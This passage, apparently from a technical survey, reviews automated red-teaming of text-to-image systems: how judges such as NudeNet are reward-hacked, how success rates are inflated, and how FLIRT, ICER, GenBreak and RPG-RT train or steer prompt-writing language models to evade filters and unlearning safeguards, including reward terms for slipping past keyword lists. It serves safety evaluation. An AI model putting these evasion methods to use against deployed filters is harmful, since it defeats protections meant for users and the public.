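Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this effect in three earlier methods that train a prompt writer. They ran each method with its usual judge, or a similar one, and then rescored the same output with the calibrated Gemini judge. Curiosity-driven red teaming gives the prompt writer extra reward for novel prompts. FGPI has a vision-language model criticize each image and rewrite the prompt, and RPG-RT trains its prompt writer on comparisons between more and less successful prompts.

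| Method | Target | Success with its usual judge | Success with calibrated Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | Open generator with a loose filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style training | Open generator with a loose filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL-E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The first result is a clear case of reward hacking, since every success disappeared when the judge changed. The last row exaggerates the drop because the denominator changes from prompts to images. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so the fair comparison is between 52% of prompts and at most 9%, which is still a large drop. In the calibration sample, most of the few DALL-E 3 images that NudeNet flagged were real violations. After RPG-RT had trained against NudeNet, almost none of the images it flagged were.

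RPG-RT, described by Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, uses a detector to sort pictures into safe and unsafe, and its training favors prompts from the unsafe group. It then uses the same sorted pictures to train a second model that scores how harmful each picture is. If a detector such as NudeNet flags a harmless picture, the training favors the prompt that produced it, and the second model also learns from the mistake.

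The published success rates on DALL-E 3 are 85.71% for FGPI and 31.33% for RPG-RT. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, count a success if a text detector passes the prompt and an image detector flags a picture. The loop uses the same detectors for feedback and rewrites the prompt until they report a success. The 85.71% therefore measures how often the loop satisfied its own detectors, and people may have agreed with far fewer of those verdicts.

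Kharlapenko and colleagues' results cast serious doubt on these figures but don't directly refute them. They couldn't find usable code or training data for FGPI, so they wrote their own version from the description and tested it on an open generator instead of DALL-E 3. Their comparison also covers only female nudity, whereas FGPI covers seven kinds of harm. The case against RPG-RT's figure is stronger because they used the method's public code, and their run on a safeguarded version of Stable Diffusion reached 75%, close to the published 77%. But the ten prompts in the original DALL-E 3 test were unavailable, so they substituted 33 others, and OpenAI may have changed DALL-E 3 in the meantime.

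Earlier successes can disappear on retesting because the prompts themselves fail, as well as because the original judge was weak. Kharlapenko and colleagues also reran SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, three methods that disguise a forbidden request. All three succeeded on 92–100% of prompts against open models, as their papers had reported, but on none against DALL-E 3, even when scored by the methods' own judges.

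Training with a better judge helps. When the team replaced each method's usual reward with the calibrated Gemini score, the success rate on the open generator rose from 0% to 13.0% of images for curiosity-driven red teaming and from 2.9% to 8.3% for the FGPI-style method. RPG-RT rose from 0.3% to 1.7% on DALL-E 3. However, Gemini supplied both the reward and the final count, so part of the gain may come from hacking the judge. In RISE's best run on DALL-E 3, Gemini counted 24.4% of prompts as successes, but human reviewers confirmed only 13.3%, rejecting almost half of the prompts Gemini had passed.

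Defenses face the same problem. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* uses NudeNet's signal to steer a generator away from nudity, so NudeNet may not measure the result fairly. A generator that avoids everything NudeNet recognizes will score well with NudeNet whatever else it draws. The paper calls this a circular dependency and adds two vision-language models as independent judges. A tester running a search can likewise keep a second judge, of a different type, out of the loop and use it to check the results. A success rate that falls sharply with the second judge is an early warning of reward hacking, and the check requires no extra target calls.

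### Random errors and systematic errors

Mehrabi and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tested how judge errors affect FLIRT. They ran the search on Stable Diffusion and randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels from Q16 and NudeNet, so some safe pictures counted as unsafe and vice versa. They compared four versions of FLIRT, which differ in how they choose examples for the prompt writer, and an older method from Perez and colleagues.

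The version that keeps the highest-scoring examples had the highest success rate at every noise level, with 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6%. The order of the others varied. The version that replaces its oldest example each time scored 39.0%, then 72.6%, then 39.6%, and at the highest noise level it fell just behind the older method. Each run used a single set of seed prompts, so these swings may be due to chance. Mehrabi and colleagues took the results as evidence that their findings hold despite flaws in the classifiers. The results do show that the best method can still work when the classifiers make random errors.

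Random errors are mild because they treat every method alike. If a judge flips a share ε of its labels at random, and α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (1 − ε) × α + ε × (1 − α)

With 20% of labels flipped, a method with a true rate of 60% would appear to score 56%, and one with a true rate of 30% would appear to score 38%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the better method still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Random errors also don't give a search a pattern to learn. If a mushroom picture gets a high score by accident, the next one probably won't, and the search will try something else.

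A judge that always flags mushrooms might have an error rate of only 2% on a varied test set, far below the noise in FLIRT's test, but it repeats the error every time a search produces another mushroom picture. This greatly inflates the success rate of a method that happens to draw mushrooms, but not that of a method that finds real umbrellas.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula in a study of success rates for attacks on chatbots:

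measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of violations it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. In one example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the first system appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. It misses more violations on the first system and wrongly flags more harmless outputs on the second.

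Differences like this occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe reply from the chatbot Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' table, InternVL2's precision is 70% on Leonardo.ai and 19% on Nano Banana Pro, so comparing the two systems by that judge's raw scores would make Nano Banana Pro look much less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

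### From scored images to a success rate

Suppose a prompt has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe image on each draw. If a tester generates three images and counts the prompt as successful when at least one is unsafe, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 1 − 0.857 = 14.3%

Suppose an attack counts as a success when at least one of its images is unsafe, and each image independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe. The success rate is then 5% with one image and 40.1% with ten. The generator is equally safe in both cases, and the rate rises only because the tester generated more images.

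The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of failing. If 5% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the rates per image and per prompt are both 5%, however many images the tester draws. With three draws per prompt, an average of 5% per image could therefore mean that anywhere from 5% to 14.3% of prompts fail at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a chatbot. About 20% of single replies were harmful at most settings, but settings that made the replies more random spread the risk over more prompts, and far more prompts then produced at least one harmful reply in 49 tries.

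Comparing success rates can be misleading when methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published chatbot study in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method got 392 replies to each request and needed only one to be harmful, while the established method got a single reply. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a simple attack on Llama 2, a chatbot with strong safety training, by repeating the plain request 50 times at a very random setting. It worked on 83% of requests, while most of the 17 elaborate attacks in another study had scored below 60% on the same model. The equivalent control for an image search is to generate an image from each seed prompt as many times as the method calls the target.

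Drawing more images per prompt also produces more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, drawing three images per prompt makes 14.3% of harmless prompts look like successes. A loop that rewrites a prompt until the judge flags an image has the same problem. With one image per round and a 10% false alarm rate, 41% of searches that produce only harmless images would be counted as successes within five rounds.

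The best remedy is for people to check every flagged picture. When there are too many, a tester can check a sample and scale the rate down. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, where the Gemini judge counted 54.9% of prompts as successful. On a human-labeled sample from that system, its precision was 38%, so they multiplied:

54.9% × 0.38 = 20.9%

The adjusted figure is much closer to the truth than the raw one, but it removes false alarms without adding back the violations that the judge missed. Dividing the adjusted figure by the judge's recall on the same sample, 75%, gives about 28%.

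It also applies a precision measured on single images to a rate that counts prompts. Each prompt had three images and counted as a success if at least one was a violation. If the judge flags two images from one prompt, each with a 38% chance of being a real violation, and its errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.62², or 62%. The errors probably aren't independent, since images from one prompt tend to look alike, so the right figure for such a prompt is between 38% and 62%.

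The sample is also small. The judge flagged about 40 pictures and was right about 15 of them. Given sampling error alone, the true precision could easily be anywhere from about 24% to 53%, which would put the adjusted rate between 13% and 29%. This uncertainty adds to the other two problems, and the single figure of 20.9% doesn't reflect it.

Precision also depends on how often the system fails, so a tester can't assume that precision measured on one target will hold for another. In this sample, the judge caught 75% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless images. About one image in five was a violation, so the judge's precision was 38%. If only one image in 50 were a violation, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%, and 19 of every 20 flagged images would be harmless. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore checked every flagged image when the judged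 rate was in single digits. This lowered the rate for self-injury on DALL-E 3 from 1.8% to 0.9%.

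## Searching by changing the examples the prompt writer sees

Once a tester has a reliable judge, the judge's scores have to influence what the prompt writer, a language model, does next. Changing the text the model reads before it writes, while leaving the model itself unchanged, takes the least compute.

A language model continues whatever text it receives. If that text lists four descriptions of rainy streets, the model will probably write a fifth. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its context (the text in front of it) while its weights stay fixed. An in-context search uses the judge's scores to decide which examples go into the context. Changing the examples affects the next prompt, and the tester needs no training data or training hardware. If the tester deletes the examples, the prompt writer returns to how it was before the search.

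### FLIRT's four rules

In FLIRT, the prompt writer sees an instruction that describes the task and four example prompts. People write the starting examples, choosing ones likely to produce unsafe images. In each round, the prompt writer writes one new prompt, the generator makes one image from it, and two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, each estimate the probability that the image is unsafe. The prompt succeeds if either probability is above 0.5.

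When a prompt fails, the examples stay the same, but the writer chooses its words partly at random, so it still produces a different prompt in the next round. When a prompt succeeds, the program can put it among the examples, and Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for doing so.

Under "first in, first out," each successful prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest example drops off. After four successes, no human-written examples remain. If half the prompts succeed, that takes about eight rounds, after which the prompt writer imitates only its own output. The search can then drift away from the harm the tester had in mind.

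"Last in, first out" keeps the search on its subject by changing only one of the four examples throughout the run. Each new success replaces the previous one, so the search can't build on more than one discovery at a time.

The scoring rule treats the four examples as a list to improve. It gives a list X a total score, which is a weighted sum of objectives:

Score(X) = λ₁ × O₁(X) + λ₂ × O₂(X) + …

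Each O measures something the tester wants, and each λ is its weight. For effectiveness, O is the sum of the NudeNet and Q16 probabilities of the four examples, so one example can contribute at most 2. For diversity, O is the sum of the differences between each pair of examples. A further objective favors prompts that a text classifier rates as harmless. After each success, the program compares the current list with the four lists made by replacing one of its examples with the new prompt, and keeps the list with the highest score.

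The last rule combines scoring with "last in, first out." Only one position can change, and only if the new prompt raises the score. Since the same prompt could stay there indefinitely, the program replaces it after four rounds without an update.

### A scoring update in numbers

Suppose the four examples, A, B, C and D, have combined classifier scores of 1.20, 0.70, 0.95 and 1.40, so the list scores 4.25. The writer produces a new prompt, E, whose picture scores 1.10. B is the most unusual of the four examples, and E closely resembles D. With both weights set to 1, the five possible lists might compare as follows.

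| Change to the list | Effectiveness | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A, B, C and D | 4.25 | 3.5 | 7.75 |
| E replaces A | 4.15 | 2.9 | 7.05 |
| E replaces B | 4.65 | 2.0 | 6.65 |
| E replaces C | 4.40 | 2.8 | 7.20 |
| E replaces D | 3.95 | 2.9 | 6.85 |

If only effectiveness counts, E should replace B, the example with the lowest score. The lowest-scoring example is always the best one to replace when the objective is a plain sum over the examples, so the program can skip the comparison. It stores one score per example, finds the lowest, and replaces that example if the new prompt scores higher. Mehrabi and colleagues call this the greedy version of the algorithm.

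The shortcut fails when the score includes diversity, because the value of an example depends on the other three. With equal weights, replacing B is the worst of the five options, and the program should reject E. Below a diversity weight of about 0.27, replacing B is the best option again. The tester's weights therefore determine what the search collects, so a published success rate is hard to interpret unless the weights are reported with it.

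These comparisons require no more calls to the generator, because the program already has the classifier scores and computes similarity from the text of the prompts.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

Mehrabi and colleagues ran FLIRT for 1,000 rounds against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and against the four strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski and colleagues' steering method. The prompt writer was GPT-Neo, an open 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The scoring rule measured only effectiveness. Each round produces one prompt and one picture, so the success rate is the same per prompt and per picture.

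The comparison method, from Perez and colleagues, uses feedback only once. The writer produces 1,000 prompts from the instruction, and the classifiers score the resulting pictures. The program then draws examples from this pool, and is about 55 times as likely to draw a prompt whose two scores average 0.9 as one whose scores average 0.5. The writer produces 1,000 new prompts from these examples. The table gives success rates averaged over three sets of seed prompts.

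| Target | First in, first out | Last in, first out | Scoring | Scoring with last in, first out | Few-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.2% | 63.1% | 85.2% | 69.7% | 33.6% |
| Safe, weak | 61.6% | 61.3% | 79.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% |
| Safe, medium | 54.7% | 49.8% | 90.8% | 56.3% | 23.9% |
| Safe, strong | 67.3% | 38.8% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 18.6% |
| Safe, maximum | 46.7% | 33.3% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 14.1% |

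Scoring beat the baseline on every target and needed 1,000 pictures, compared with the baseline's 2,000. The other rankings are uncertain. With "last in, first out" on plain Stable Diffusion, the standard deviation across the three seed sets was 26.7 points, larger than the gap between that rule's result and either of the two closest results. On the maximum setting, "first in, first out" beat scoring by less than six points, with a standard deviation of 21.4.

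The two rules that keep three human-written examples did steadily worse as the safeguard got stronger, as expected, but Scoring did better on the medium setting than on the unprotected model. Scoring can replace all four examples, so it can settle on a few prompts that work and repeat them. Only 30.8% of its prompts on the medium setting were unique. A high success rate achieved this way shows that the safeguard has at least one serious hole, but it is much weaker evidence of how many there are.

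FLIRT also got past Stable Diffusion's image filter. With the first seed set, scoring succeeded on 93.2% of prompts without the filter and 86.3% with it. The choice of prompt writer made a bigger difference against the strongest safeguard. On the maximum setting, with the same seed set, scoring reached 38.0% when BLOOM, an open model with 3 billion parameters, wrote the prompts, and 77.1% when the 7-billion-parameter Falcon did, so a developer who tested only with BLOOM would have overestimated the safeguard.

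### How much the seeds contribute

FLIRT had a head start because it began with four human-written examples that were likely to work, while the baseline began with only an instruction. The comparison lacks a control run in which the prompt writer sees the same four examples in all 1,000 rounds.

Some of the team's other experiments partly fill this gap by varying how many of the four seeds produced unsafe pictures on their own. With two such seeds, scoring succeeded more than 90% of the time. With none, it still succeeded more than 40% of the time, although the instruction continued to ask for violent and inappropriate content. So the loop can reach unsafe pictures on a weakly protected model without unsafe seeds, but its margin over the baseline's 33.6% is then much smaller.

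The rate also depended on how detailed the seeds and instruction were. It was 93.2% when both described the wanted picture closely, 79.3% with vaguer seeds, and 69.5% when the instruction was vaguer too. The generator and the algorithm were the same in all three runs, so the 24-point difference came entirely from how people worded the starting text.

Many of FLIRT's prompts shared little wording with the seeds, though. Mehrabi and colleagues measured this by finding the longest sequence of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, that each prompt shared with its closest seed. When they instead produced 1,000 variations by swapping words and adding or deleting text, nearly all of them stayed close to a seed.

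### Repeating FLIRT on newer generators

These results are from 2023, and newer generators have since replaced the models in the table. FLIRT has usually done worse in later studies that use it as a baseline. Cao and colleagues tested it only on nudity in 2025 and used only NudeNet to judge the images. It succeeded on 41.9% of images against the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, half the original figure, and on 26.1% against the maximum setting. Part of that drop must come from leaving out Q16, which flags many more kinds of image. The success rate was 36.1% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 1.9% against AdvUnlearn.

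On DALL-E 3, FLIRT had no recorded successes in 300 images. This rules out frequent successes but not occasional ones, because NudeNet caught only 8% of the explicit DALL-E 3 images in the human-labeled sample described earlier. If that rate applied here, FLIRT could have produced 36 explicit images and still had a 5% chance that NudeNet would flag none of them.

Ma and colleagues ran FLIRT on two more recent open generators in 2026, and had to change its scoring first. A rule that rewards only the picture pushes the writer toward openly explicit prompts, which a prompt filter will block. They therefore subtracted a share of the prompt's own harmfulness:

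score = 0.8 × harm in the image − 0.2 × harm in the prompt

With this change, FLIRT succeeded on 50.1% of prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 49.3% for FLUX when Gemma judged the images. Human annotators, by majority vote, accepted only 5.0% of the FLUX prompts they examined. FLIRT still works as a search on newer open models, but its success rate depends on the judge at least as much as it did in 2023.

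### ICER's memory of past successes

FLIRT holds four examples at a time and discards any it replaces. It accepts any unsafe image rather than aiming for a particular one. ICER, a method by Chin and colleagues, instead uses a frozen language model to rewrite one specific request at a time. It keeps the rewrites that work in a memory and draws examples from it when rewriting other requests.

As the memory grows, the program has to choose which successes to show the writer. Always choosing the one with the best record would leave newer entries untried, while choosing at random would waste calls on bad ones. ICER uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for this kind of choice. In its usual form, the program counts how often each entry has led to another success and how often it hasn't. For each entry it draws a random number from a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible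 given that record:

θ ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

The program then uses the entry with the highest draw. If an entry has helped in 8 of 10 attempts, its draws average 0.75 and usually fall near that value. An untried entry could have any success rate, so its draws spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its draw is higher than the proven entry's 25% of the time. If it then fails three times in a row, its draw is higher only about 1% of the time. The search therefore tests new entries but soon rarely uses those that don't help.

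ICER's similarity test also keeps the search from drifting to whatever subject is easiest to attack. FLIRT has nothing comparable. The test makes success harder, so the two methods' success rates can't be compared directly.

Chin and colleagues tested ICER against six safety mechanisms. Although ICER had access only to the generated images, it beat the white-box method P4D at eliciting nudity from a model protected by the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. It also beat two white-box methods at getting a model to generate churches after AdvUnlearn had erased that concept.

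Chin and colleagues argue that effective red teaming needs only a frozen language model, a reliable reward signal and the experience gathered during the search. Other studies support the claim about experience. When Ma and colleagues removed the memory of high-scoring prompts from their method, ADVPIE, its success rate on sexual content fell from 37.7% to 21.8%, lower than the 27.3% it reached with all the feedback removed. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) extends FLIRT's approach to conversations with chatbots and keeps a log of everything the search has tried. Against the chatbot Llama Maverick, the search succeeded 33.0% of the time when the writer saw only past successes, 21.7% when it saw a labeled mix of successes and failures, and 16.2% when it saw only failures. A writer probably imitates its examples to some degree even when the instruction tells it not to.

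The "reliable reward" is the weak part of the argument. ICER relied on NudeNet, which misses most violations on strict commercial products, and a blocked request gives no reward. The claim holds for open models that usually return an image, but those are the easiest systems to test.

### When to use an in-context search

This approach suits a tester who can make only a limited number of calls to the target and cannot train a model, when the target fails fairly often. FLIRT uses 1,000 calls, while AutoPrompt needs roughly 68,000 pictures to train for one kind of harm. The tester can change the prompt writer in minutes and can read the current examples to see where the search is heading. But the search doesn't produce a trained model that can write prompts for a new target in one step.

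FLIRT scores each prompt from a single image and, under its scoring rule, keeps that score. A prompt that produces an unsafe image one time in ten can earn a high score by chance and stay on the list for hundreds of rounds while the prompt writer imitates it. Generating three or four more images before adding a prompt to the list would catch most of these cases. This would add little computation because only prompts that have already produced an unsafe image need the extra images.

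Adding the two classifiers' scores also favors some harms over others. A picture that contains both nudity and blood can score close to 2, while one that contains only blood will usually score about 1, because NudeNet doesn't detect violence. A search that starts with seeds for both may therefore fill its list with nudity. A tester who cares about violence should run a separate search with a judge that scores only violence. Running each search from several seed sets, including a harmless one, shows how much the result depends on the starting text.

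A search that never gets started is much harder to fix. FLIRT changes its examples only after a success, so until then every round draws from the same context. If the seed prompts succeed once in 1,000 calls, there is a 37% chance that a run of 1,000 rounds will end without a single update. Better seeds would help, but developers of commercial systems often block the well-known ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that training the prompt writer doesn't remove this dependence on seeds either. On DALL-E 3, RPG-RT, which adjusts the prompt writer's weights, mostly recombined pieces of its human-written seeds. When they gave it simpler seeds, it found nothing that their calibrated judge accepted.

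## Training a prompt writer by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the prompt writer's weights, which an in-context search leaves unchanged, so the model retains what it learned from thousands of attempts. After training, it can write new prompts in seconds without calling the target system. However, training takes thousands of target calls, often tens of thousands, and the tester doesn't get the short list of examples that shows where an in-context search is heading.

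### What the training maximizes

Most methods build on an objective that Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) set out for chatbots in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*. It applies equally well to images:

objective = average of [ R(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) ]

Training starts from an instruction z, such as "write a prompt like this example." The prompt writer π answers with a prompt x, and π(x | z) is the probability that it writes exactly that prompt. The target system turns x into an image y, and R(y) is the judge's score for the image. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the original language model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer has strayed from that copy:

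KL(π, π_ref) = average of log( π(x | z) / π_ref(x | z) ), taken over the prompts that π writes

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to prompts, and it grows when the writer assigns high probability to prompts that the original would rarely produce. The tester chooses β, the weight of this penalty. The penalty discourages repetition and keeps the prompts close to ordinary language, because the original model rarely writes gibberish.

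The writer that maximizes this objective gives each prompt a probability proportional to π_ref(x | z) × exp(R / β), where R is the prompt's average score. This distribution can be very sensitive to β. Suppose 1% of the original model's prompts in the umbrella search describe rain and score 0.9, and all the others score 0.1. The optimal writer then mentions rain in 2% of its prompts with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.2, and 97% with β = 0.1.

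Perez and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained their question writer. With a weight of 0.4 on the penalty and 0.6 on the reinforcement learning signal, its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, most of its questions contained the same word.

Hong and colleagues tried several values of β in a test where a small language model continued the opening of a movie review. Higher values gave more varied prompts but fewer toxic continuations, and no value gave both variety and toxicity. They suggest this is because training reinforces the first few prompts that work and nothing in the objective rewards new ones, so they added a novelty reward. A rising success rate doesn't reveal the loss of variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three training runs against a chatbot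 in which the variety of the attacks fell to 61–63% of its original level while their success kept improving.

### How a score changes the weights

Reinforcement learning trains the prompt writer by trial and error and needs only images from the target. This helps because a black-box target gives no gradient, and the judge's score doesn't show which word to change. The program tries several prompts and raises the probability of those that scored well. It can do this because it has the prompt writer's weights, so it can calculate how to make any given prompt more or less likely.

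Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for training models on mathematics, compares prompts in groups. The writer produces several prompts from the same instruction, and each one gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four prompts in the umbrella search earn 0.05, 0.10, 0.27 and 0.74. The average is 0.29, and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.7, −0.1 and +1.7. The update makes the last prompt more likely and the others less likely. The program limits how much a single batch can change the probability of any token, because one lucky image could otherwise push the writer far in the wrong direction. If every prompt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the writer learns nothing from that group.

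### GenBreak's two stages

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) used GRPO to train its prompt writer, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model with about one billion parameters. The prompt writer was trained against Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, each behind two text classifiers and Stable Diffusion's image filter. Training requires gray-box access.

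In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the writer learns to imitate examples from two collections. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 2,000 prompts for each of three harms: nudity, violence and hate. The team set aside 500 per harm as seed prompts and paired each with ten others chosen at random. The random pairing teaches the writer to answer one example with a different prompt about the same harm.

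The second collection came from an in-context search, in which a larger language model without safety training made 20 attempts from each seed prompt against Stable Diffusion 2.1, with its earlier attempts and their scores in its context. The team kept the best 20%, about 2,000 prompts per harm. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a writer already trained on thousands of successful or nearly successful prompts. The writer's instruction also includes the team's advice on disguising a request.

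Fine-tuning took about two hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Reinforcement learning then took about 60 hours for each combination of generator and harm, or 360 hours in total for the two generators and three harms. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of images, but their settings appear to imply roughly 64,000 per trained writer, similar to AutoPrompt's figure.

### GenBreak's rewards

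Three parts of the reward depend on h, the harm score of the image. With the team's usual weights, they add up to

h + 0.6 × h × pass + 1.0 × h × clean

Here pass is 1 if both the prompt and the image get through every filter, and clean is 1 if the prompt contains no word from a list of explicit terms. Each is 0 otherwise.

The harm score averages several classifiers to make reward hacking harder. For nudity, the team averages NudeNet, LLaVA Guard and a classifier built on CLIP. For violence and hate, it uses only the last two. Averaging these two gives less protection than it seems to, because LLaVA Guard's verdict is always 0 or 1. Their average therefore passes the success threshold of 0.5 if and only if LLaVA Guard flags the image.

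The filter term multiplies the bonus by the harm score because harmless images also pass filters. Suppose that the umbrella search instead added a flat 0.6 for passing. An empty beach with an umbrella score of 0.02 would get a reward of 0.62, while a blocked image with a score of 0.5 would get only 0.5, so training would push the writer toward empty beaches. With the multiplication, the beach gets about 0.03 and the blocked image still gets 0.5, so training pushes the writer toward prompts like the blocked one. If the writer then finds a version that passes the filter, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

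The word-list term works the same way. Some commercial services refuse a prompt because of a single word, and earlier methods relied heavily on such words. Stable Diffusion 3 rarely produced nudity without them, so the team raised the term's weight from 1 to 5 for that model and harm.

Three more reward terms encourage variety in wording, meaning and images by subtracting a measure of similarity to the latest 1,000 prompts or images. After long training, the writer began to exploit these terms by scattering punctuation through its prompts, which made them look different from earlier ones. The detector used for the existing gibberish penalty didn't catch this, so Wang and colleagues added a rule that subtracts 1 from the reward of any prompt with unusual characters, consecutive punctuation marks or too much punctuation.

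### GenBreak's results

After training, the writer produced ten prompts from each of the 500 seed prompts, and the target generated one image per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that passed all the filters on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and produced an image with a harm score above 0.5.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBreak | 60.8% | 89.7% | 84.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.0% | 18.7% |
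| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 2.9% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| *ART* | 0.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The gap comes more from the rewards than from the training algorithm. Plain reinforcement learning was very good at producing harmful images, with higher average harm scores than GenBreak (0.84 for nudity and 0.99 for violence). But its reward ignored the filters, which blocked almost everything it produced. The reward for curiosity-driven red teaming ignored them too. A fairer comparison would reward every method for passing the filters.

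Plain reinforcement learning beat GenBreak once, succeeding on 99.1% of hate prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 against GenBreak's 95.0%. It did this by writing nearly the same prompt every time. All of its successful prompts contained words from the list, so a developer could block them with a simple keyword filter. By contrast, 89.5% of GenBreak's prompts succeeded without such words.

GenBreak's own success rates need some caution because the classifiers that supplied the reward also judged success, and the paper reports no human labels. For hate on Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenBreak's average harm score was 0.54. LLaVA Guard must have flagged at least 84.6% of the images, so the other classifier can't have averaged more than about 0.24, and the two disagreed about many images. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average was 0.94, and they mostly agreed. The test also reused the seed prompts from training,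 so it doesn't show how well the prompt writer handles new ones.

The team then removed parts of the reward and trained the writer again to elicit nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Without the filter term, the writer struggled to get past the filters. Without the word-list term, it went back to explicit words. The rewards for varied prompts also kept the writer from settling too early on mediocre prompts. This mattered most for the hardest goal, producing a harmful image that gets past the filters from a prompt with no listed words. The reward for varied images slightly worsened some other measures, and the team treats it as optional.

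This experiment varied only the reward terms. It didn't test the writer after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the 60 hours of reinforcement learning may account for most of the success or only part of it. Adding that control would take little extra work, since training already produces this model before reinforcement learning starts.

### How RPG-RT ranks its attempts

RPG-RT (Cao et al., NeurIPS 2025) needs only the access of an ordinary user and learns from refusals as well as images. The writer is Vicuna-7B, an open language model with little safety training. In each round, it rewrites every starting prompt 30 times, and the program sends the versions to the target. Each version results in a refusal, a safe image or an unsafe image. The program then ranks the versions and trains the writer on the ranking. It does this for ten rounds.

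The program ranks an unsafe image above both a refusal and a safe image. It ranks two safe images, or two unsafe ones, by a finer score. It doesn't rank refusals against safe images, because a refusal may mean that the prompt came close to producing something forbidden.

These rules produce many comparisons from few calls. Suppose 30 versions of a prompt lead to 5 unsafe images, 15 safe ones and 10 refusals. Comparing each unsafe image with every safe image and refusal gives 125 pairs, and comparing images of the same kind gives another 115, so the writer can learn from 240 pairs after 30 calls.

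The finer score is

score = harm + c × similarity

Similarity compares the new image with reference images that an unprotected model made from the original prompt. CLIP could measure this directly, but it might rate two images as similar either because they show the same scene or because both are explicit. Cao and colleagues therefore train a small model to split CLIP's description of an image into a harm score and a description of everything else. The small model learns from pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, made from versions of the same prompt. Training raises the harm score for the unsafe image and keeps the rest of the description the same for both. It also keeps the similarity between different scenes close to CLIP's measure and makes sure the two parts together still contain the original information.

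This model's predictions matched the detector's well on images not used in training, with an F1 score of 0.91, though that score counts matching the detector's mistakes as correct.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the writer on the ranked pairs. For a preferred prompt w and a less preferred prompt l, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

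The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the writer makes w more likely and l less likely than the original model did. DPO is derived from the objective with the KL penalty, and β again controls how far the writer can stray from the original model. Because DPO needs only a ranking, the program never has to assign a score to a refusal.

### RPG-RT's results

Cao and colleagues compared methods for eliciting nude images from 19 protected versions of Stable Diffusion, using 95 prompts from I2P. They generated 30 images for each starting prompt and reported the share that NudeNet flagged. RPG-RT had the highest rate on 18 of the 19 systems. It reached 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 43.2% against Stable Diffusion's own image filter, and 13.9% against a combination of three safeguards. The exception was the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, where Ring-A-Bell,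 an older method, reached 44.9% and RPG-RT reached 41.2%.

Success rates are higher when counted by prompt than by image. Against AdvUnlearn, RPG-RT succeeded on 40.4% of images, but every starting prompt led to at least one unsafe image in 30 tries. FLIRT succeeded on 1.9% of images but 47.4% of prompts against the same system. Comparing RPG-RT's image rate with FLIRT's prompt rate would wrongly rank FLIRT higher.

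The results also depend strongly on the weight c, which the tester chooses. Against Stable Diffusion's image filter, the success rate was 77.7% with c = 1, 43.2% with c = 2 and 23.1% with c = 3. As c rose from 1 to 3, the images' average similarity to the references rose from 0.66 to 0.74, on a scale where unrelated images score about 0.5. Cao and colleagues chose 2 as a compromise. Testers would choose a lower value to find any unsafe image and a higher one to study users who have a particular image in mind.

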